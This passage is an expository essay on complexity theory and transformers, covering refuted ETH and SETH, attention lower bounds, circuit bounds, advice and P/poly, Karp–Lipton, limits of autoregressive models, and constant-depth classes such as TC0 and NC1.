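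Researchers had used both conjectures to argue that many other problems are hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that a reduction from A to B also provides an algorithm for A if B is easy. Here the problem at the end of the chain of reductions was to find which edges of a sparse graph lie in a triangle. Other researchers had shown that 3SUM and shortest paths both reduce to a lopsided version of this problem, originally as evidence that it was hard. A fast algorithm for that version then gave faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths too.

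This also removes a possible defence of Sikka and Sikka's Floyd–Warshall example. Before October 2026, they could have cited a widely accepted conjecture to support the exponent in the example's n³ step count.

### Whether P ≠ NP is still a good bet

P versus NP remains open. Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that none of the 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released on 6 October brought the question closer to an answer.

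The failure of three widely believed conjectures in one month is still a reason to ask how good the evidence for P ≠ NP is. Gasarch distinguishes P ≠ NP from those conjectures because if 3-SAT is in P, then so is every problem in NP, including thousands that people in many fields have tried to solve quickly. He knew of no comparable theorem for the other conjectures. A faster algorithm for 3SUM slightly speeds up a few dozen related problems. P = NP is therefore a much more far-reaching claim, but that doesn't prove it false.

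Scott Aaronson, in his 2014 blog post *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, put the probability of P ≠ NP closer to 99% than to 50%. His main evidence was that, for many problems, known algorithms fall just short of what would prove P = NP. One example is Set Cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a list so that together they contain all of n items. A simple greedy algorithm always finds a collection at most about ln n times larger than the smallest one. Researchers later proved that a polynomial-time algorithm that guaranteed even slightly better, such as 0.9·ln n, would make P equal to NP. Aaronson argued that so many near misses would be strange if P equalled NP.

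But Aaronson also took near misses as evidence that 3-SAT takes exponential time. He and two colleagues had found an algorithm that approximately solves a certain kind of game of size s in about s^(log s) steps, and a way to turn a 3-SAT formula with n variables into a game of size about 2^√n. Up to constants in the exponents, combining the two takes (2^√n)^√n = 2ⁿ steps, no better than trying every assignment. A slightly faster algorithm or a slightly smaller game would have refuted ETH. Since 3-SAT turned out not to need exponential time, near misses are weaker evidence for P ≠ NP than they seemed in 2014. Still, the refutation of ETH lowered the exponent in 3-SAT's running time by only a slowly growing factor, while a proof of P = NP would have to lower it to a constant multiple of log n.

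Theorists disagree about how close P versus NP is to being solved. In early November, Fortnow wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the problem needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about circuits that add and multiply. Two days later, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". The algebraic result doesn't settle P versus NP, because it concerns circuits that compute a polynomial as an algebraic expression. Zhou explains that a Boolean circuit only has to give the right value when the inputs are zeros and ones.

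The deduction about networks still holds after the October refutations because it doesn't depend on ETH. It compares a polynomial running time with one that grows faster than any polynomial, so a faster algorithm would threaten it only by running in polynomial time. The new algorithm does not. At n = 65,536, n¹⁰⁰ is 2¹⁶⁰⁰, while the new running time is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ if its hidden constant is 1.

More precise claims have lost their support. ETH, for instance, would have implied that a model spending polynomial time on each token needs an exponential number of tokens to solve the hardest 3-SAT formulas. P ≠ NP implies only that no polynomial number of tokens is enough.

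### Attention and the strong form of ETH

SETH also supported some well-known results about transformers. In 2023 two groups (Alman and Song; Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde) used SETH or one of its consequences to argue that no algorithm can compute attention in substantially less than N² time.

The link is a problem called Orthogonal Vectors. Given a list of vectors of zeros and ones, it asks whether two of them are orthogonal, meaning that they have no position where both contain a 1. The obvious method compares all pairs. Ryan Williams showed in 2005 that a much faster one would refute SETH, and the reduction goes as follows:

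1. Split the n variables of a k-SAT formula into two halves, and list all 2^(n/2) assignments to each half.
2. Turn each half-assignment into a vector with one entry per clause. The entry is 0 if the half-assignment already makes the clause true, and 1 if it doesn't.
3. Look for a vector from the first list and one from the second that are orthogonal. In such a pair, at least one half makes each clause true, so together they satisfy the formula.

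For 40 variables, each list has about a million vectors, and there are 2⁴⁰ pairs. If an algorithm could search M vectors in M^(2−ε) steps, then with M = 2^(n/2) it would decide the formula in about 2^((1−ε/2)n) steps, which SETH forbids when the clauses are long enough. (A preliminary step keeps the number of clauses, and therefore the length of the vectors, small.)

Attention can solve Orthogonal Vectors. The queries are the vectors in the first list, and the keys are the vectors in the second list with every sign reversed. Each score is minus the number of positions where both vectors have a 1, so it is zero for an orthogonal pair and negative for any other. If the queries are scaled up enough, softmax puts nearly all its weight on the largest scores, and the output shows whether any score was zero. A fast algorithm for attention would therefore give a fast algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors,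 which would in turn give one for k-SAT.

*Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) summarises exactly when the conditional N² bound applies. Duman Keles and her colleagues obtained the bound for exact and approximate attention when the number of entries in each query and key grows faster than log N. Alman and Song studied vectors with about log N entries and found a sharp threshold in the size of those entries. If the entries are well below √(log N) in size, an algorithm can approximate attention very accurately in close to linear time. Once they reach about √(log N), the conditional N² bound applies.

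Now that SETH has been refuted, it no longer rules out a fast algorithm for attention, but the lower bound on attention's running time may still be correct. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list Orthogonal Vectors as one of the few problems that their new method did not speed up, and Fortnow stresses that refuting SETH doesn't refute its consequences. Researchers can still assume directly that Orthogonal Vectors takes about N² time, but SETH no longer supports that assumption. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) proposes a replacement hypothesis about formulas whose clauses get longer as the number of variables grows, because OpenAI's algorithm has a guarantee only for clauses of fixed length.

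These bounds never applied to vectors of fixed length. Huang and Chen give an algorithm for that case that runs in close to linear time when queries and keys have two or three entries, and in about N^1.94 time when they have 64. These running times omit factors that depend on the number of entries, so the method may not be faster on a real model.

None of this changes the number of operations that a standard transformer performs. If someone did find an exact method that took far less than N² time, impossibility arguments would become stronger. A faster algorithm could then compute anything a forward pass can, so a smaller lower bound would be enough to prove that a forward pass can't solve a problem.

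### Lower bounds that need no assumption

Some lower bounds don't depend on any conjecture. A striking recent example concerns matrix multiplication. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in fewer than n³ operations, and for decades researchers looked for the smallest possible exponent. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, up to an arbitrarily small increase, and in November it proved that no lower exponent is possible. Zhou records that the result holds over every field, meaning every number system where addition, subtraction, multiplication and division work as usual.

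Matrix multiplication, Sikka and Sikka's example, therefore now has a proved lower bound of about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. The bound doesn't help their argument, because a forward pass can perform enough operations for even the textbook method, which takes n³ multiplications.

For 3-SAT, the proved bounds are weaker still. If every one of n input bits can affect the answer, a circuit of two-input gates needs at least n − 1 gates to connect them all. Checking whether eight bits are all 1, for example, takes seven gates. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) improves this bound to about (17/7)n gates for one binary encoding of formulas. The paper's smallest case has 31 clauses on 31 variables and takes 558 bits, for which (17/7)n is about 1,355. The proved bound is lower than that because smaller terms have to be subtracted.

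Their circuits may use any two-input gates and have any depth. For other specific functions, researchers had reached slightly larger multiples. Yianni and Allahyar cite a 2026 lower bound by Mishra and Santhanam of about 4n for a function in P. Yet nearly all functions need exponentially large circuits, as *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) points out. There are 2^(2ⁿ) yes-or-no functions of n bits and far fewer small circuits, so most functions can't have one. This counting argument doesn't identify a hard function, and it can't show that 3-SAT is one.

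In late November Daniel Weis obtained the first bound that grows faster than any multiple of n. Zhou reports that Weis applied one of OpenAI's new theorems to show that a certain problem in P needs at least on the order of n·(log n)^η gates, for some constant η > 0. Zhou extended the bound to particular encodings of 3-SAT. The best general bound is therefore still barely above linear, and even n·log n would be only about 5,100 for the 558-bit formulas. By comparison, the small Llama model from Sikka and Sikka's test would use about 6 × 10¹¹ operations in a pass on such a formula if each of its 93 literals took one token.

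Zhou's bound also has little to do with search. It already holds for formulas in which every clause has a single literal, or the same literal three times. Such a formula has a solution unless some variable appears both with and without a negation, and sorting the variable names is enough to check this. The bound applies to 3-SAT because a 3-SAT circuit has to handle these easy formulas too, but the proof accounts only for the work of comparing the names. Nobody has yet proved that the hard formulas require more than that.

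### Exhaustive search below 2^131071 variables

The refutation of ETH also shows that an asymptotic theorem can have little bearing on inputs of realistic size. OpenAI's paper gives two versions of its algorithm, and in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider used the paper's parameters to work out when each one stops trying every assignment. The version in the main text does an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. The version in an appendix does the same on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Both versions therefore try every assignment on any formula that fits in a computer's memory, as ETH led people to expect.

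*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) compares Anthropic's version with the best previous algorithms rather than with exhaustive search. For counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin calculated that Anthropic's version would become faster at about 2^33858 clauses, and his improvements lowered this to 2^420. For 3-SAT formulas in general, he estimates that even the improved version would become faster only at around 2^(8.6 billion) variables. He also proved that a broad class of algorithms built on the same plan can't gain anything on general formulas below about 2^6000 variables. Fortnow expects that the method will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, the refined form of backtracking that practical SAT solvers use.

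P ≠ NP is an asymptotic statement of the same kind. It would still be true if some algorithm decided every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables in n² steps and slowed down only after that. Nobody expects such an algorithm to exist, but ruling out a network that handles formulas of 1,000 variables would require a lower bound for formulas of that size, which P ≠ NP doesn't provide.

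## Fixed weights and inputs of limited length

Every real network has a maximum input length, so a theorem about ever longer formulas may never apply to it. Stockmeyer and Meyer acknowledge this objection to lower bounds in general in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*. They also point out that when input length is limited, a lower bound has to count the size of the machine as well as its running time. Such a problem has finitely many inputs, so a machine can store all the answers in a table and find the right one in about the time it takes to read the input.

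Scott Aaronson made a similar point about conversation in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). If people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before they decide whether the other party is conscious, a table could list every possible conversation up to that length, with a suitable next reply for each. The table would not fit inside the observable universe, but it is finite, so anyone who argues that no program could hold such a conversation has to argue about the resources the program would need.

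For 3-SAT, the table quickly becomes too large. With 20 variables there are 9,120 possible clauses, and about 10²⁰⁸ ways to choose 85 of them. A model with three billion weights of 16 bits each can store at most 4.8 × 10¹⁰ bits. Except for very small formulas, it can't store a separate answer for each one, so its weights would have to encode something that many formulas have in common.

### Training as advice

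Choosing a network's weights can take far more computation than any later use of the network. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per token as a forward pass, because it also computes how to change each weight. Training a model on ten trillion tokens therefore takes about thirty trillion times as much computation as generating one token of an answer, and the weights may preserve some of the results of that computation.

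Complexity theorists call this kind of precomputed help "advice". It is an extra string that an algorithm receives along with its input, and it may depend on the input's length but not on the input itself. The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers can use such advice. The test picks a number a and does a quick calculation that every prime passes and that a composite number fails for at least three quarters of the possible choices of a. Every 32-bit composite fails for at least one of the choices 2, 7 and 61. Establishing this took a long computation, but anyone who knows the three numbers has a fast test that is always correct for numbers of that length.

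P/poly is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length. Moshkovitz (2016), in *Circuits and Karp-Lipton*, shows that these are the same problems that have polynomial-size circuits, with a separate circuit for each input length. The advice can describe the circuit for a given length, and conversely, a circuit that runs the algorithm can have the advice built in. A trained network fits this definition well if we treat its architecture as the algorithm and its weights as the advice.

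The definition doesn't require a method for finding the advice, so P/poly contains even some undecidable problems. For example, if a problem has only one input of each length, a string of n ones, then one bit of advice per length is enough to give the right answer, even if no algorithm can compute that bit. A proof that a problem lies outside P/poly would therefore apply to every possible training method, and even to weights that no training method could find.

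### The Karp–Lipton theorem

The argument from P ≠ NP does not rule out polynomial-size circuits that solve 3-SAT at every input length but that no fast method can construct. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if such circuits exist, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level, which most theorists consider unlikely.

The polynomial hierarchy extends NP. A problem in NP is to decide whether some certificate passes a quick check. The second level also contains problems of deciding whether there is some u such that every v passes a quick check, such as whether a player has a move that wins against every reply. Each further level adds another alternation between "some" and "every". If the hierarchy collapsed to the second level, every problem at a higher level could be restated as a second-level problem.

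The key step in the proof is swapping the order of "every" and "some" in a question such as whether, for every u, there is some v that makes a formula φ(u, v) true.

1. For a fixed u, finding v is a satisfiability problem, which translates into 3-SAT.
2. If a small circuit decides 3-SAT, then a somewhat larger circuit C can also find solutions, one variable at a time.
3. The original question then has the same answer as a new one: is there a circuit C such that, for every u, the v that C produces makes φ(u, v) true?

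The new question starts with "some" instead of "every". A faulty circuit can't cause a false "yes", because the check tests the v that the circuit produces. Since the order of "some" and "every" can be swapped this way, all problems in the higher levels also belong to the second.

The theorem extends the deduction about networks to weights obtained by any method. Unless the hierarchy collapses, no family of polynomial-size networks solves 3-SAT at every length, even if its designers train a new network for each length and have unlimited time to do so. This requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. If the hierarchy doesn't collapse, then P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved the converse.

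The conclusion is also still asymptotic, and such statements may imply little about inputs of realistic length, as Szeider's thresholds for the new 3-SAT algorithm show.

### Text that is easy to check but hard to continue

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) applied this theory to language models in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*. The usual language models are autoregressive, which means that they predict each symbol of a text from the symbols before it. The researchers assumed that NP is not contained in P/poly, which is true if the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse. Under this assumption, they proved that there are distributions over texts that no autoregressive model can represent with polynomial time per symbol and polynomially many parameters, even though a program can quickly compute the relative weight of any complete text.

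A made-up language shows how this can happen. Each text consists of a 3-SAT formula on n variables, followed by either "1" and a satisfying assignment or "0" and n zeros. All valid texts with formulas of a given size are equally likely. A complete text is easy to check by going through the clauses.

Suppose a model is given a formula with s solutions and has to predict the next symbol. There are s ways to continue with "1" and one way to continue with "0", so the correct probability of "1" is s/(s + 1). This is 0 if the formula has no solution and at least 1/2 otherwise. A model that was always within 0.2 of the correct probability would therefore decide 3-SAT, because its prediction would be above 1/4 exactly when the formula has a solution. If its parameters grew polynomially with the length of the text, 3-SAT would be in P/poly.

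Lin and colleagues allow any amount of computation and data for training. They even allow "oracle" parameters, the best possible values whether or not anyone could find them. They also show that the failure extends to yes-or-no questions that an engineer might use a language model to answer, even though those questions can be solved quickly by other means. A model that scores a text by multiplying next-symbol probabilities must get those probabilities right, and some of them are hard to compute.

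The theorem doesn't apply if the number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial. Such a model could store the right prediction for every formula of m bits in a table with 2ᵐ entries. Each entry's address has only m bits, so lookup stays fast even when the table is enormous. This helps only a model that reads a small part of its memory at a time. An ordinary transformer multiplies by all its weights in every pass, so storing such a table in them would slow it down.

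*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a related theorem that assumes only P ≠ NP. It shows that for some polynomial-time autoregressive model and some polynomial-time test that accepts or rejects each of its outputs, no polynomial-time autoregressive model can produce exactly the accepted texts. Both the assumption and the result are weaker than those of Lin and colleagues, whose theorem covers models with new parameters for each length as well as a single program that handles all lengths.

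Both theorems concern the worst case, but the forum post *Theoretical limitations of autoregressive models* bases a similar limit on the assumption that factoring the product of two primes is hard on average. A program can quickly pick two large primes, multiply them, and print the product followed by the primes. An autoregressive model that has just printed the product has to factor it to continue correctly.

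The difficulty in this example comes from the order of the text, since the program knows the primes before it prints their product. Lin and colleagues list models with hidden variables as one way around their theorem. In the made-up language, such a model could choose a hidden assignment, write clauses that it satisfies, and then reveal it. But the probability of a given text becomes hard to compute, because many hidden choices could have produced it. The theorem also doesn't apply to energy-based models, which LeCun favours. They can score a complete text quickly, but they lack an efficient way to generate one.

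Hidden variables don't help as much when a user supplies the formula, since the model then can't choose the solution first. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) shows that a similar difficulty remains even with exact next-token probabilities. Finding the most probable complete sentence is NP-hard (at least as hard as 3-SAT). Computing exact probabilities for texts of a fixed length with a required ending is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a formula. These problems become tractable for a much simpler model in which each token depends only on the one before it.

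### Testing every assignment at once

None of these results shows that search needs many serial steps. A program that tests assignments one by one takes a long time, but the tests are independent, so a large enough circuit can run them all at once.

Each of the eight possible clauses on a, b and c rules out one assignment. The circuit has one input bit for each possible clause, set to 1 if the clause is in the formula. It also has one unit per assignment, which outputs 1 if the clause that rules out that assignment is absent. Formula H contains seven of the eight clauses, so only the unit for "all false" outputs 1. An "or" gate connected to all eight units then outputs 1, which means H has a solution. Another "or" gate, connected only to the four units for assignments in which a is true, outputs 0 for H and 1 for formula E. The circuit finds the value of a in two steps for either formula,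 although backtracking takes much longer on H than on E.

The same plan works for n variables. Each unit checks that the formula contains none of the clauses its assignment would violate. There is one such clause for every choice of three variables, or 9,880 for n = 40. In a transformer's feed-forward step, a unit can do this by computing 1 minus the number of violated clauses and setting negative results to zero, so it outputs 1 for a solution and 0 for anything else. The next matrix can add up the outputs to count the solutions. With 2ⁿ units and vectors wide enough to hold the clause bits, a single feed-forward step would therefore solve 3-SAT by exhaustive search.

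| Variables | Units, one per assignment |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8 |
| 40 | about 10¹² |
| 300 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

At 40 variables, each of the 10¹² units needs 9,880 connections, for a total of about 10¹⁶. At 300 variables, the circuit would need more units than there are atoms in the observable universe, but its depth would stay the same. Even with two-input gates, which combine their inputs in stages, the circuit for 40 variables needs only about 54 levels, with 14 to check the clauses and 40 to combine the assignments.

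A network can therefore substitute one resource for another. For formulas with 20 variables and 85 clauses, the simplest way of using each resource requires the following amounts.

| Resource | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Look up the formula in a table | about 10²⁰⁸ entries |
| Width | Test all assignments at once | 1,048,576 units |
| Depth | Test assignments one after another | up to 1,048,576 tests in sequence |

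The table lists what three crude methods require, and cleverer methods require less. But it shows why we can't conclude that a network is unable to search just because it is shallow. We would also have to show that it is too narrow to search in parallel and too small to store what it needs.

### SHA-1 applied 500 times

A long chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, is a better candidate for a problem that needs depth. Jonathan Marcus proposed one in *LLMs and computation complexity*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He compared two unfinished sentences. One is about the richest country in North America and stops at "the United States of", while the other must end with the result of applying SHA-1 to "abc123" 500 times. Because a language model spends the same amount of time on each token, Marcus concluded that it can never complete the second sentence correctly.

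SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into 160 bits that look random. It puts each 512-bit block of the text through 80 rounds. Each round mixes five 32-bit numbers and passes the result to the next. The text "abc123" fits into one block, and so does each hash, so applying SHA-1 500 times, each time to the previous result, takes 500 × 80 = 40,000 rounds in sequence.

Suppose a network has 100 layers and each layer can complete one round. After the last layer, the network would have finished the first application of SHA-1 and a quarter of the second. To finish all 40,000 rounds in one forward pass, each layer would have to complete 400. Writing the answer over several tokens doesn't help, because even the first character depends on all 40,000 rounds.

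The whole calculation takes only around half a million operations on 32-bit numbers, at a dozen or so per round, while the small Llama model that Sikka and Sikka tested uses 6.4 billion operations per token. If a network fails at this calculation, a shortage of serial steps is a much better explanation than a shortage of operations. That explanation isn't proven, though, because nobody has ruled out a substantial shortcut through repeated SHA-1, even though none is known.

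A commenter replied to Marcus that a larger network could do the calculation for short texts. A designer could lay out the 500 applications one after another in a network with tens of thousands of layers. A network could also, in principle, store the answers for strings like "abc123" and avoid the 40,000 rounds. There are 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, strings of six lower-case letters and digits. At 20 bytes each, their answers take up about 44 gigabytes, which is less than the weights of many large language models. Computing them in advance takes about 10¹² applications of SHA-1.

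Another participant answered that this doesn't help much, because the size of the network has to keep growing with the problem. For strings of twelve characters instead of six, the answers in the table would take up about 95 million terabytes. A network that adds layers instead grows more slowly, since doubling the number of applications only doubles the number of rounds, but any fixed number of layers is still too few once there are enough applications.

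Both replies are correct, but they address different claims. A language model could complete the sentence about "abc123", but it is very plausible that any given model fails once the text is long enough and the number of applications is large enough. Marcus accepted that a sufficiently large model could handle small cases.

He still doubted that training could find the right weights. Training improves a network through many small changes, each of which should make its answers slightly better. But a calculation of SHA-1 that is almost right gives a completely wrong hash, so there may be no series of small improvements that leads to the correct calculation. The doubt is reasonable for a network that sees only texts and their final hashes. It is weaker for a network that stores answers, which can improve a little with each answer it memorises. It doesn't apply if a designer sets the weights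 by hand.

Suitable weights could therefore exist without anyone being able to find them. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with a similar point about conversation, that an efficient program that passes for human might exist but take exponential resources to find. P/poly requires only that the weights exist, so a network could satisfy every limit that Karp–Lipton implies and still be impossible to train.

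### Claims that include a size

Calling a forward pass "constant time" tends to hide how large the constant is. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, another forum essay, makes the same claim about GPT-3 but grants that the constant is very large. The essay lists this limitation among the ideas behind its forecast of artificial general intelligence around 2030, whereas Marcus took it as a reason to worry less about the near future. One reply to Marcus observed that a person with limited time to think also performs only a constant amount of computation. If that were enough to rule out solving hard problems, people couldn't solve them either.

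In the same discussion, a participant suggested replacing the claim about constant time with statements about the smallest network that can solve a problem of a given size. A useful claim would specify how many layers and weights the network has and the largest problem it can handle. Such a claim could be true or false of an actual model, unlike an appeal to P ≠ NP alone.

Stockmeyer and Meyer proved a claim of this form. They studied the problem of deciding which statements are true in a logical language about whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers. The language has 63 symbols, so each symbol fits in six bits and a statement of 610 symbols takes 3,660 bits. They proved that any circuit that decides all statements of this length has more than 10¹²⁵ gates. They estimated that the known universe could hold at most 10¹²⁵ protons, even if they were packed tightly together. A circuit that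 makes random choices and only has to be right with probability 2/3 still needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates for statements of 614 symbols.

The proof works because short statements in this language can describe enormous calculations. One can list functions in order, define f as the first that no circuit below a certain size can compute, and write a short statement about each value of f. A small circuit that decided all such statements would also compute f, which contradicts the definition.

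This bound needs no unproved assumption, and it applies to forward passes. For 610 tokens, the small Llama model performs about 4 × 10¹² operations. Even if each operation took a million gates, the total would be 4 × 10¹⁸ gates, which is below the bound, so the model must get some of these statements wrong. But the same is true of every computer anyone could build, even one that runs for a billion years.

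Nobody has a comparable result for 3-SAT. Stockmeyer and Meyer explain that such large calculations don't seem to have compact descriptions as NP-complete problems, so their method probably won't work there. For SHA-1, one could claim that no transformer with 100 layers and a trillion weights can give the correct first token of the result of applying SHA-1 500 times, for every starting string of 20 letters and digits. There are more than 10³¹ such strings, far too many to store, and each layer would have to compute 400 rounds. The claim is very likely true, but it depends on the unproved assumption that SHA-1 has no shortcut.

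## What constant depth rules out

A forward pass is poorly suited to repeated SHA-1 because each round needs the previous round's output, and a network has a fixed number of layers. The strongest formal version of the argument generalises this and concerns serial steps rather than total time. Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute everything a fixed number of layers can. Most theorists believe that many problems have no such circuits. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve those problems at every input length.

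This version covers every possible setting of the weights, so it avoids Sikka and Sikka's mistake of confusing a problem with the textbook method for solving it. Unlike the deduction from P ≠ NP, it is also specific to the forward pass, because a program that takes more steps in sequence can avoid the limit.

### From layers to gates

In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a forward pass of a transformer with logarithmic precision stays within TC0, the class for constant-depth circuits with majority gates. Logarithmic precision means that for an input of N tokens, every number in the network has at most c·log₂N bits, for some constant c. This is a natural choice because log₂N bits are just enough to record a position among N tokens. Sixteen bits, for example, can distinguish 65,536 positions. David Chiang later extended the result to more precise arithmetic.

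The proof replaces each operation in the network with a shallow circuit. A multiplication, a division or the exponential function in softmax takes one or two numbers as input, with at most 2c·log₂N bits in total. There are only N²ᶜ possible inputs of that length, so the circuit can contain a table of all the answers. The table has one AND gate to recognise each possible input and one OR gate for each bit of the answer. Its size is polynomial in N, and its depth is the same for every N.

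Attention also has to add up N numbers to form a weighted average. Together they have too many bits for a table, so the circuit needs majority gates. Suppose it has to add four numbers between 0 and 7, each written with three bits. For each number, four wires run from the bit worth 4, two from the bit worth 2 and one from the bit worth 1. The sum equals the number of wires, out of 28, that carry a 1.

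To test whether the sum is at least 10, the circuit adds ten wires that always carry a 1 and connects all 38 to a majority gate. The gate outputs 1 if more than 19 wires carry a 1, which happens exactly when the sum is at least 10. The circuit has one such gate for every possible sum, all running in parallel, and their outputs together determine the total. For N numbers of c·log₂N bits, each gate needs fewer than 2Nᶜ⁺¹ wires, which is polynomial in N. Floating-point numbers can cover too wide a range for this method, but other TC0 circuits can add numbers with polynomially many bits, as Krishnan and Mossel (2026) note in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*.

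A layer is a fixed sequence of such operations, which the circuit can carry out for all tokens and pairs of tokens in parallel. If one layer takes 30 levels of gates, then 100 layers take 3,000 levels, whether the input has a thousand tokens or a billion. The total depth therefore doesn't grow with the input.

Because the weights are the same at every length, a simple program can print the circuit for any input length N. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) calls this version of the class "logspace-uniform" TC0 because the program needs only logarithmic memory.

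### Constant precision and parity

Li and colleagues argue that logarithmic precision is too generous, because real networks use 16-bit or 32-bit numbers regardless of the length of the text. They proved that if each number has a constant number of bits and the result of every addition is rounded, a forward pass doesn't need majority gates. This puts it in AC0, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with polynomially many "and", "or" and "not" gates.

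Rounding makes the difference because it stops a running total from counting very far. In the standard 16-bit format, a total that grows by 1 at a time gets stuck at 2,048 because the format can't represent 2,049. Adding the same number to two totals and rounding the results never reverses their order. Repeatedly adding the same number therefore moves a total in one direction until it sticks, so the total can't alternate between two values to track whether a count is odd or even.

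Parity, the problem of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, is the classic example outside AC0. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved this in 1984 without any unproved assumption. Majority is also outside AC0 but is in TC0, so AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0. *Hardness of "Infinite Energy" Puzzles* (2026) describes a puzzle that is likewise in TC0 but not in AC0. Whether it has a solution depends mainly on whether one set is at least twice as large as another, so its only difficulty is counting.

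Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers can't recognise parity or balanced parentheses at every length. When attention averages over N tokens with similar weights, changing one token moves the result only by order 1/N, but it reverses the parity of the string. Peng and colleagues point out that Hahn's limits seem to take effect only for unrealistically long inputs, and that other researchers have found transformers that compute these functions reliably for all practical purposes. Li and colleagues found in experiments that a single layer is enough for parity.

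The AC0 bound has a similar weakness, because a constant precision of 32 bits is a serious restriction only for texts much longer than anyone gives to a model. In the standard 32-bit floating-point format, a counter that goes up by 1 is exact until it gets stuck at 16,777,216, well beyond a context window of a million tokens. For texts up to that limit, TC0 describes the network better than AC0.

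### Permutations of five objects

Parity is in TC0 because it depends only on the number of ones, which majority gates can count. The result of applying a series of rearrangements, or permutations, also depends on their order. A permutation of five objects can be written as five digits giving each object's new position. For example, 23451 moves object 1 to position 2, object 2 to position 3, and so on, while 21345 swaps the first two. The problem is to find the combined effect of n permutations, applied from left to right.

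Take these eight permutations:

23451, 21345, 21345, 23451, 23451, 23451, 21345, 23451

The serial method tracks the current arrangement and applies one permutation at a time. The arrangement goes through 23451, 13452, 23451, 34512, 45123, 51234, 52134 and 13245. Together, the permutations swap objects 2 and 3, and finding this took seven compositions in sequence.

The other method combines neighbours in pairs:

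| Round | Results |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13452, 32451, 34512, 32451 |
| 2 | 34512, 45132 |
| 3 | 13245 |

This also takes seven compositions, but only three rounds. For n permutations, the number of rounds is log₂n, rounded up. Each composition takes a circuit of fixed size, so a polynomial-size circuit of two-input gates can solve the whole problem in depth proportional to log n. The problems that such circuits can solve make up the class NC1.

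The pairing works because five digits can summarize any stretch of the chain. SHA-1 seems to have no similarly short summary. A general summary of several rounds would have to list the result for each of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible combinations of SHA-1's five 32-bit numbers.

David Barrington proved in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is NC1-complete, which means that a very simple translation turns any problem in NC1 into this one. The translation imitates logic gates with permutations. It represents "x and y" as four permutations. If x is true, the first is 23451 and the third is 51234, which undoes the first. If y is true, the second is 31524 and the fourth is 24153, which undoes the second. If either variable is false, both of its permutations are 12345, which leaves everything in place.

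If either input is false, the remaining permutations cancel and the combined effect is 12345. If both are true, the effect is 35214. That permutation, like 23451 and 31524, moves all five objects in a single cycle, so the translation can use the result as an input to the next gate. Each level of gates makes the list four times longer, so a circuit of depth log₂n becomes a list of about n² permutations, which is polynomial in n. The method fails for four objects or fewer, because repeated cancellation eventually leaves only 12345.

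A constant-depth circuit that composed permutations would thus imply that TC0 equals NC1, and nobody has found one. A circuit can save rounds by combining b permutations at once, but a table for this has 120ᵇ entries, since five objects have 120 permutations. Composing a million permutations in six rounds requires b = 10 and a table with about 6 × 10²⁰ entries. Three rounds require b = 100 and about 10²⁰⁸ entries. For any fixed number of rounds, the table grows faster than every polynomial in n. A better constant-depth method might avoid such a table, but none exists if TC0 ≠ NC1, as is conjectured.

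For a real model, however, log₂n is small. Twenty rounds are enough to combine 1,048,576 permutations, and a transformer could complete one round per layer. Attention fetches the partner's result from an earlier token. If each permutation of five objects is stored as 25 zeros and ones that record where each object goes, a feed-forward step with 125 units can then compose the two permutations. Each unit represents one combination of starting, middle and final positions, and outputs 1 if the first permutation moves an object from the starting position to the middle one and the second moves it from there to the final one.

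A designer could therefore build a 20-layer transformer that composes a million permutations in one forward pass. With 96 layers, the same construction would work for 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸. TC0 ≠ NC1 implies that every network with a fixed number of layers fails on long enough inputs, but those inputs may be longer than any text people could write. If a language model cannot compose a hundred permutations in one pass, it probably has enough layers, and its training is a more likely cause.

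### What each exclusion assumes

Other problems seem to need far more than log n rounds. One is circuit evaluation, which means computing a circuit's output from a description of the circuit and the values of its input bits. Evaluating the gates in order takes about one step per gate, but nobody knows how to reduce a circuit that is thousands of levels deep to a few dozen rounds without adding an enormous number of gates. Every problem in P can be translated into circuit evaluation, so a fast parallel method for it would work for all of P.

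Li and colleagues give repeated squaring as another example. The task is to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number m after each squaring. Anyone who knows the prime factors of m can take a shortcut by first reducing the enormous exponent that the squarings produce. Without the factors, no known method is substantially faster than squaring one step at a time.

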